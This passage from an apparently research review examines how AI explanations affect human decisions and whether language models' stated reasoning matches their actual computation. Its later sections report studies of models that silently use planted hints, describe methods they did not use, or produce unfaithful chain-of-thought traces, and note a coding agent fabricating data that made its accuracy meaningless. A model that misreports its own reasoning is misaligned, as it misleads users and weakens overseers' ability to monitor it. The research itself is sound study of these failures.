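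A newly qualified prescriber might look up the eGFR, compare it with 30 and then 45, recall the advice for that band and then think about the dose. After a few hundred cases, she sees 38 and goes straight to the dose. She no longer thinks of the comparisons as separate steps, and she may have to reconstruct them if a student asks how she decided. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest that comprehension can even decline as a skill becomes automatic. For example, native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly, but many could not explain the choice.

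Pathologists' explanations contain some evidence of merged steps. In *Expertise in clinical pathology*, Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) asked 13 pathologists, 12 residents and 13 medical students to diagnose seven slides of colon tissue and then explain each diagnosis aloud. They counted words such as "because", "so" and "but", which connect steps in reasoning, and compared the counts with those they would expect if the three groups used each type of word in the same proportion.

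| Reasoning words | Counted | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 159 | 97 |
| Residents | 63 | 102 |
| Pathologists | 109 | 132 |

The students reasoned at length from colours and shapes, while the pathologists more often went straight from what they saw to a judgment such as "normal" or "irregular". But the residents used even fewer reasoning words than the pathologists, relative to the expected number, so chains of reasoning do not shorten steadily with experience. Many students and residents also forgot to give some of their explanations, and they may have skipped the cases they found hardest.

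Compilation could make experts want step-by-step explanations less or more. A physician may find five written steps irritating because she makes the decision in one. But she may also value them because she can't easily produce them herself, and they let her check a judgment she reached without being aware of her reasons. A designer could try to satisfy both reactions by showing fewer, larger steps, such as "moderate impairment, so review the dose", and letting her expand one when something looks wrong.

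When experts write out a procedure for other people from memory, they are likely to leave out the steps that practice has merged, which are the ones novices need. Anyone who wants to train novices on experts' steps may therefore have to watch experts work as well as ask them what they do.

For novices, the theory suggests that timing matters as much as content. *The contributions of studying examples and solving problems to skill acquisition* compares two accounts of why worked examples help. Learners might form rules while studying the example or, as the knowledge-compilation account holds, later, while solving a problem with the example as a guide. The experiments favoured the knowledge-compilation account. Learners did worse when the problem came so long after the example that they could no longer remember it, and in that situation they learned more from solving an earlier problem than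 from studying its solution. Likewise, a nurse who reads the metformin steps and meets her next case a week later may have gained less than if she had first tried to work out the advice herself.

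## Whether people decide better with the explanation they prefer

Giving experts and novices the explanations they each prefer is good design only if they decide at least as well with those explanations. In Dhaliwal's experiment, the explanations that went with better accuracy were not the ones that users found more useful. Researchers have since run larger experiments with language models, in which they recorded people's decisions and sometimes their opinions of the explanations.

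### Liking, understanding, accuracy and reliance

People can like an explanation they don't understand, and understanding an explanation doesn't always improve their decisions. Researchers measure liking by what people choose or rate highly. They can measure understanding by asking questions about the content, although many only ask how well people feel they understood. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Reliance describes whether people accept or reject the AI's advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

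Accuracy depends on both. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $a$ the share of those cases in which the person also decides correctly, and $r$ the share of the other cases in which the person decides correctly despite the AI's mistake. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = pa + (1-p)r.$$

Suppose the metformin decision aid is right in 80% of cases. Physicians who see only its advice decide correctly in 85% of those cases ($a$) and in 40% of the rest ($r$), so their accuracy is 76%. Adding an explanation makes them agree with the aid more often, which raises $a$ to 90% and lowers $r$ to 30%. Their accuracy rises to 78%, although they miss more of the aid's mistakes. If the aid were right in only 60% of cases, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 67% to 66%. We therefore need to know $a$ and $r$ separately to tell whether an explanation helped people judge the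 advice, because average accuracy can rise simply because they agree with the aid more often.

### Satisfaction without understanding

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, meaning they only restated what they were supposed to explain. For example, one answer to why some candy sparks when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Other versions added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, or replaced the plain words with it. The table shows how jargon changed people's ratings in two of the experiments.

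| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon replaces plain words | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon replaces plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made the circular explanations more satisfying, even when it made them harder to follow. It had no such effect on complete explanations, which described each step between cause and effect. Laypeople could see the gap in a plain circular explanation, but they assumed that technical terms filled it. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" made circular explanations more satisfying. The effect shrank when people had to write their own explanation, perhaps because they then noticed what was missing.

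These were ratings of how comprehensible the texts seemed, not tests of whether readers understood them, and the texts did not come from an AI system. But a patient could easily be satisfied in the same way by "Review the metformin dose, because posological reassessment is indicated", which only repeats the advice in medical language.

Explanations can also improve understanding without reliably changing decisions. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) showed 122 people six-sentence explanations of recommendations, varying only the order of the sentences. People answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed a profile of how they had written about earlier situations, compared with 66.0% for another person's profile, 63.9% for an average profile and 73.0% when a language model chose the order. Yet Munduku and Negre found no reliable difference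 in how often people accepted the recommendation. They also cite work by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations made people more satisfied but their decisions less effective.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Martens and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn SHAP charts and counterfactuals into stories. General readers found the stories more convincing in at least 90% of cases. The SHAP stories also greatly improved how well readers understood the model's reasoning when tested, but did not affect whether they agreed with its prediction.

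### Plain prose and novices' decisions

Novices supposedly prefer facts in conversational prose, and a large dermatology experiment shows how such prose can affect their decisions. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical backgrounds whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI system that was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the system's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a language model's account of the visible features that supported the prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

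| Shown to laypeople | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The prose helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a weaker system, prose would be better only when

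$$4.8p > 6.5(1-p),$$

that is, when the AI was right in more than about 58% of cases. The overall differences between formats were not significant, but the extra harm from prose when the AI erred was ($p = 0.035$).

This calculation gives every mistake the same weight, but in cancer screening a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, so a format that raises average accuracy could still be the more dangerous one.

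Laypeople also trusted prose explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented clinical signs. More often, they cited real criteria for melanoma that the image met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, and its explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Someone who doesn't know how much asymmetry is normal can't judge whether this suggests melanoma. A factual explanation can therefore mislead people without containing an obvious falsehood. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which covers the version that Nature Medicine published in August 2026, adds that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing.

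Prose explanations also increased reliance on AI outside medicine. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Participants followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutrally worded GPT-4o explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but accuracy did not differ significantly between formats ($p = 0.44$). Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with right ones. Versions written to be extremely persuasive were no more effective than neutral ones, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language suspicious.

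*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this trade-off directly, using an AI that was right 75% of the time. As its advice went from one combined recommendation to separate, explained advice for each type of input, people lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice for every point they gained in following right advice. They would have lost a full point if they had just agreed more often with everything, so the explanations did very little to help them tell good advice from bad. At 75% accuracy, agreeing more often still improves decisions overall, because each point gained adds 0.75 points to overall accuracy and the matching loss takes away only 0.22.

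### When readers can check the prose

Prose explanations do not always work like this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave university students visual puzzles and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The puzzles required finding the missing panel in a pattern, and the LSAT questions required reasoning about a short written argument. In the main comparisons, the researchers chose problems so that the AI answered about six in ten correctly.

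On the puzzles, students who saw a language model's prose explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw its probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. In the revised version of the paper, the difference between formats is not significant ($p = 0.055$). Each format had only 20 students, who saw four wrong answers each, so it is unclear whether prose made the AI's mistakes harder to notice.

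A smaller puzzle experiment separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. The 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, but was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

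On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations did best on every measure.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85 |
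| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26 |

In this study, the explanation people rated highest also helped them most. The accuracy result is strong because it was significant against every alternative. The result on correcting wrong answers is less certain because the paper prints identical test statistics for both results, and one set is probably a copying error.

The most likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that readers could check each claim in the LSAT explanations against the argument in the question, which contained everything they needed. Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. They also warn that the AI model and the quality of the explanations differed between the tasks, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

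### Whether expertise protects people

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each skin condition. Unlike the laypeople, the physicians were hardly affected by wrong predictions, whichever explanation came with them. Prose also helped them least, raising the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.27$).

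The physicians' resilience is less impressive given that, without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy could not have dropped by 21 points, as the laypeople's did. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. The share was higher among students than among physicians. But this measure partly reflects skill, because a student who ignores the AI and misdiagnoses a difficult case looks the same as one who copies its mistake. The comparison supports the idea that expertise protects people, but it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from resisting advice and how much from knowing more.

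This protection could be weaker if physicians see the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. When they did, the share of deferential physicians increased most with prose, by 19 percentage points. But prose was also associated with a closer match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague, a benefit that a count of correct diagnoses doesn't measure.

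Resisting advice can also be a mistake. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 labelled each example, and the researchers arranged the examples so that 80% of its labels were correct. Some versions of the task added a written reason for the label, highlighted the relevant words, or did both.

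| | Tutors: label only | Tutors: label and reason | Laypeople: label only | Laypeople: label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |

Written reasons increased overreliance and reduced underreliance (both $p = 0.004$). These effects roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not change significantly. For the tutors, the formula gives a gain of 0.8 × 5.0 points and a loss of 0.2 × 9.0 points, for a net gain of 2.2 points. Reading the reasons also increased the time people spent on each example from 6 or 7 seconds to about 10 to 12. Highlighting alone had no significant effect on overreliance or underreliance.

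The overreliance figures overstate the AI's harm, because both groups got just over half of the same examples wrong without any AI. Both groups also saw the AI give five correct answers in a row at the start of each condition, which may have encouraged them to trust it.

When they saw only the label, tutors rejected correct advice more often than laypeople did. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. But the tutors were no better at the task than the laypeople. After the same short training, tutors scored 69.6% without AI and laypeople scored 71.4%. In both experiments, people with more professional experience were harder to sway. This helps if they can recognise the AI's mistakes, but it leads to worse decisions if they can't and the AI is usually right.

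Experts may also protect themselves by working differently. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use a coding agent to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without guidance, the agent tended to invent this information from the same variables it then used for prediction, which made its accuracy of about 90% meaningless. More than half of the participants' final notebooks had this flaw.

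Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, while novices more often handed over important decisions. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Those who trusted the agent more were more satisfied and confident, but their work was no better. The study had only 20 people and no random assignment, so these are only associations. Still, they suggest that an expert might want steps from a system because she can check the work one part at a time.

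### Reasoning steps for radiologists

The best evidence that steps help experts comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Three groups received advice from GPT-4. One got a plain answer with at most a brief reason, another got a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possible conditions with reasons for each), and the third got a chain-of-thought explanation, in which the researchers had told the model to explain step by step.

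| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no support | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – | – |
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points ($p = 0.15$) | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first condition), 80% (any of five) | 2.5 points ($p = 0.45$) | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points ($p = 0.001$) | 30% |

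Chain of thought therefore beat the plain answer by 7.2 points and the differential diagnosis by 9.7. The first difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, so a designer who asked only for their opinions would have had no reason to choose chain of thought.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. The table supports this in comparison with a differential diagnosis, which radiologists usually followed even when its first condition was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions can look complete and discourage people from considering a sixth. But radiologists who saw reasoning steps followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a plain answer, so better error detection can't be the main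 reason for the 7.2 points.

Part of the advantage probably came from better advice. The step-by-step instruction changed GPT-4's answers as well as its explanations, and GPT-4 got one more case in twenty right than with the plain instruction, which alone could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. Chain of thought still led to higher accuracy than the plain answer after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct ($p = 0.016$). But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, chain of thought no longer had a significant effect. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% with no support. This test used fewer cases, so it could have missed a real difference.

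It is also debatable whether the winning texts were procedural. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass behind an eye that had been blind for years, and more masses in her liver. The chain-of-thought text opens with the diagnosis, cancer that has spread from the eye, and then lists supporting findings under headings such as "Imaging Findings". This is closer to facts arranged as an argument than to a sequence of inferences. Whether it matches how GPT-4 reached the answer is a separate question of faithfulness. The experiment also had no novices, so it can't show that such texts suit experts in particular.

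### Decision steps for novices

The best recent evidence on steps that tell a person what to do concerns novices. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked 456 people who had never tutored maths to reply to primary school pupils' mistakes, such as answering 99 to 6 × 9 + 2. Most participants first read a set of decision steps. One set came from researchers' interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o generated the others, two of them from 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' replies. The table shows how far the novices' replies fell short of experts' replies to the same mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 10.

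| Steps that novices read | Novices | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| From GPT-4o, with conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| From GPT-4o, with conversations, no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who read the last set of steps did about as well as the experts, and significantly better than every other group. Their replies were more caring than those of novices who read the steps from the interviews, but not significantly more useful. GPT-4o's list included a step for acknowledging the pupil's effort and another for ending with encouragement, whereas the interview version mentioned encouragement only as one of many options. Perhaps the experts encouraged pupils so automatically that they did not think of it as a step. This would fit the theory of knowledge compilation,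 which predicts that experts leave out steps that practice has merged.

GPT-4o both wrote the steps and graded the replies, so the scores may be biased towards the kind of encouragement its steps recommend. Cho and colleagues got consistent results with other language models, but no pupils read the replies, so we don't know whether pupils would learn more from them.

This experiment counts against giving novices only facts, since a short list of steps was enough to improve their replies. But it had no group that read facts about how children learn, so it can't show that steps work better than facts. Smedley and colleagues had earlier found that facts improved accounting students' problem solving, while steps did not clearly help. The tasks may explain the difference. Anyone can act on "acknowledge the pupil's effort" without further knowledge, but a student who reads "compare the two ratios"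 needs to know what the ratios mean.

### Which explanations helped whom

Factual explanations in conversational prose are a risky default for novices. They made novices agree with the AI more, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The LSAT experiment suggests that prose is safer when it points to things readers can check. A patient can check that 38 is the latest eGFR on the laboratory report, and may catch a mistake by doing so. She can't check that a value of 38 calls for a lower dose, so that statement is mainly a reason to agree. Some evidence supports giving steps to novices who have to act, at least if they already know how to carry out each step.

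For experts, the two medical experiments seem to conflict, since radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning and primary care physicians did best with the prediction alone. The physicians' result may be due to chance, but the explanations also differed in what they offered. A description of a mole's border covers something a physician can already see, whereas an argument linking an old eye problem to masses in the liver may save a doctor real effort. Experts probably benefit from an explanation when it makes a connection they would otherwise have to find, as cognitive load theory would also predict.

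GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote most of the texts in these experiments, and current systems are better. As $p$ rises, agreeing with the AI will be correct more often, so persuasive prose will tend to improve average accuracy. But people will also encounter fewer AI mistakes, and each one may come with a more convincing explanation.

None of these experiments compared factual with procedural explanations while keeping everything else the same. The radiology formats differed in how many diagnoses they offered and how often GPT-4 was right, and the skin experiment had no procedural explanation. The experiment with four metformin texts, proposed earlier for measuring preferences, could make this comparison if it also recorded people's decisions and the decision aid were wrong in some cases.

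None of them directly tested whether people do better with the explanation they prefer. An experimenter could test this by asking each person which kind they prefer and then assigning one at random. Let $d_F$ be the accuracy with facts minus the accuracy with steps among people who prefer facts, and $d_P$ the same difference among people who prefer steps. If $d_F$ is positive and $d_P$ is negative, people do better with the kind they prefer, and a system should let them choose. If both are positive, both groups do better with facts. For example, if people who prefer steps score 78% with facts and 73% with steps, giving them steps would lower their accuracy by 5 percentage points, though they might well be happier with the result.

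## Whether the stated procedure is the one the system used

A physician can check a decision aid by reading its steps only if those are the steps it took. Unlike MYCIN, a language model keeps no record of its steps to display. If it writes "the eGFR is above 30 but below 45, so the dose needs a review", the same words could be a claim about how prescribers decide or about how the model decided.

### How a model describes a method and how it describes itself

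A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. When someone asks how to review a metformin dose, the model draws on patterns it learned from guidelines, textbooks and similar writing. It produces an answer the same way when someone asks how it reached its own advice, and its training text probably contains far more about how people review doses than about the model's own workings. Both answers are likely to be fluent and medically correct, but nothing in the process guarantees that the second accurately describes how the model reached its advice.

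*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's report with its computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and left out the lookup. The method it described is correct, so a mathematics teacher would find nothing wrong with the description.

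Many models also write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer, because the model predicts later text from earlier text, but they don't have to. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. The model wrongly calculates the longest side as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change and gets the right perimeter, 30. Following the written steps would have given 33, so the model must have done some of the calculation outside them.

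Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. A domain expert can judge only soundness by reading the trace. Soundness is also a poor guide to the other three conditions because, as Barez and colleagues accept, a trace could accurately describe a model's bad reasoning.

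### The hint test

The basic test of faithfulness needs no access to a model's internals. Researchers ask a multiple-choice medical question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as that a senior colleague favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful trace should include it. A trace that justifies C only by kidney function leaves out a cause, even if every sentence about kidneys is true.

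*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test, with misleading hints, to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. These models write a long trace in a separate section before their visible answer. The table covers the 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The figure for "both" is the total minus the other three figures.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
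|---|---|
| Both trace and visible answer | 32.3% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the traces in nearly nine cases out of ten, but in the visible answers in a third. Many users see only the answer and whatever explanation comes with it, so they rely on the less faithful text. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint.

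Models are less likely to use a hint without mentioning it when using it requires a calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) measured how often eleven models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often they gave that answer with no hint. With easy hints, the result was above zero for every model, though about ten times as high for some as for others. With hints that required a calculation, such as one that gives the answer's number as the remainder of 47 divided by 5, most models rarely used the hint without mentioning it. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, whose result was 17 percentage points.

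A likely reason is that a model has to write out a calculation it can't complete internally, which leaves evidence in the trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also concludes that a task's difficulty affects whether the trace matters to the answer. For simple advice like "Review the metformin dose", the trace may have no effect, because a capable model can match 38 to a band without writing anything down.

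Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, caution that the hint test can overstate unfaithfulness. A trace that omits the hint may still include other considerations that mattered. The test can also miss unfaithfulness because it covers only the influences that researchers plant, which excludes the lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results also depend on the choice of questions. When *CoTs remain monitorable* kept only questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer correctly, the model followed complex hints about half as often.

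### Explanations that predict what a model will do

Other experiments are more favourable to traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers inserted text into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. Over 99% of answers contained a certain expected element before the insertion, and this share fell by 73 to 92 percentage points afterwards, depending on the model and the inserted text. The traces therefore influenced the answers, but, as the title indicates, the models did not report the insertion as the reason.

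Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. Imagine that a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. A faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age, and an observer who reads it should be better at predicting the second. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

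$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that an explanation provides. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 9/30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions of its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer did, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

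Some explanations misled the observers. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if all five language models that served as observers made the wrong prediction after reading it.

| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Many ethicists would accept the stated principle, but the model did not follow it consistently. The best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the observers' mistakes, so they were informative but far from complete. The observers were also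 language models, and people might learn more or less from the same explanations.

Newer models may not produce more faithful reasoning traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios. OpenAI also found that the model could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. If traces are most faithful when a model needs them, readers have less reason to trust the traces of a model that needs them less often. Anthropic's internal scores still show unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman recommend combining hint tests with tests that alter or paraphrase the trace, because each detects a different failure. As of October 2026, none of the three leading developers had published results from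 the full set of tests.

### What a domain expert can verify

A physician has the knowledge to check most of a reasoning trace about metformin, but she can't tell from reading it whether the system used that reasoning to reach its answer.

| Statement in the trace | How the physician can check it |
|---|---|
| The latest eGFR is 38 | Look at the laboratory record |
| A value of 30–44 calls for weighing benefit and risk | Compare it with local guidance |
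| The program gave this advice because the value was 38 | Change the value and run the program again |

The last check requires access that few physicians have, and it can show that a trace is faulty but not that it is complete. If the advice stays the same with an eGFR of 90, the original value was not needed to produce it, and the trace is at least incomplete. If the advice disappears, the value mattered, but the patient's age or a phrase in an old letter might have mattered too. The physician would have to vary those as well, and could never be sure that she had tried everything.

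Whether this matters depends on what the doctor wants to know. To treat her current patient, she needs a good argument for the advice, and the argument can be good even if the model reached the advice another way. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, for instance, could have benefited from the chain-of-thought texts even if those texts didn't reflect how the model reached its answers. To decide whether to trust the program with the next patient, she needs to know which inputs affect its advice. A program that bases its advice on age but cites kidney function would look reliable for an elderly patient with an eGFR of 38, but could miss a younger patient with the same result.

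A correct answer does not show that the system used its stated procedure either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. Experts may therefore gain false confidence from agreeing with a program, since they can confirm its answer and stated method and still know little about the process that produced the answer. Some researchers make the same mistake. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought, and judged that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on the trace to interpret the model.

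Readers can catch a false reason themselves when it is a claim about text they can see. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open models chose between short profiles and explained why they had rejected one. About 32% of the specific reasons named a fact as missing when the profile contained it. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the models again. In one set of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not replicate in a second set.

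### The procedure "actually applied"

The law sometimes requires a true account of the procedure, whatever the reader would prefer. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator, relying on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The firm told CK that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and it sent her a score indicating very good credit. This explanation was intelligible but did not fit the refusal, which was based on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

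An Austrian court ruled that the firm had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and a second court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm now had to disclose. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court read this as a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. It chose this reading partly because the Czech and Polish versions of the law use words meaning "procedure" and "principles" where the English has "logic".

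The Court reasoned that people can't properly exercise their right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would therefore not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining. If a firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

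In this report's terms, the Court requires a short and faithful reasoning trace. A textbook account of how lenders judge risk would not meet the standard, because it describes the field's method rather than the procedure the system applied. But the Court also suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. Such a counterfactual is a factual explanation, so a layperson who prefers facts can be given them, provided they are true of the system.

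The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it would probably not apply when a physician weighs the metformin advice for herself. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes two newer laws that extend further. The Consumer Credit Directive applies when a credit check merely involves automated processing of personal data. Under the AI Act, people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

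### Whether existing methods can meet the standard

Critics object that current explanation methods can't deliver what the Court requires. A language model's account of its own decision may be false, as the hint tests show. Górski argues more generally that technical explanations are often unusable for consumers and not always faithful to the model. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which firms comply on paper and the consumer learns nothing useful.

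In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that even an accurate explanation may not help someone contest a decision. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that the bank would have accepted someone almost identical to her. She objects that people so alike should get the same decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it could be the other person's acceptance. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchor rules and for LIME, a method that estimates how each input affects decisions in similar cases.

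Counterfactuals can also lead people to false conclusions. An applicant told that her account balance was too low will naturally assume that a higher one would get her the loan. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that this assumption can be wrong when the boundary between acceptance and rejection has a complicated shape. It proposes attaching a note on what the applicant may validly conclude.

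Górski answers the objection by asking for a justification instead. He argues that we expect a judge to connect the facts of the case to the law by reasoned argument, not to report which neurons fired, and that a lender should do the same. A justification would give consumers something they could dispute, but it would not replace the Court's standard, because a lender could write a persuasive one for a decision that its system had reached on other grounds. CK needed to know why the actual assessment had gone against her, and she could not have learned that from a good argument for refusing customers like her.

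Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people other kinds of evidence. A firm could disclose the data it used, so that the applicant can correct errors, and let her try different values to see whether a correction would change the result. It could also report whether equally good models disagree about her. If a share $q$ of those models would accept her, then

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(q, 1-q),$$

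where $P(\text{wrong})$ is the chance that a model drawn at random from the set misjudges her. If four models out of ten would accept her and six would reject her, at least four must be wrong, whichever answer is right. This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

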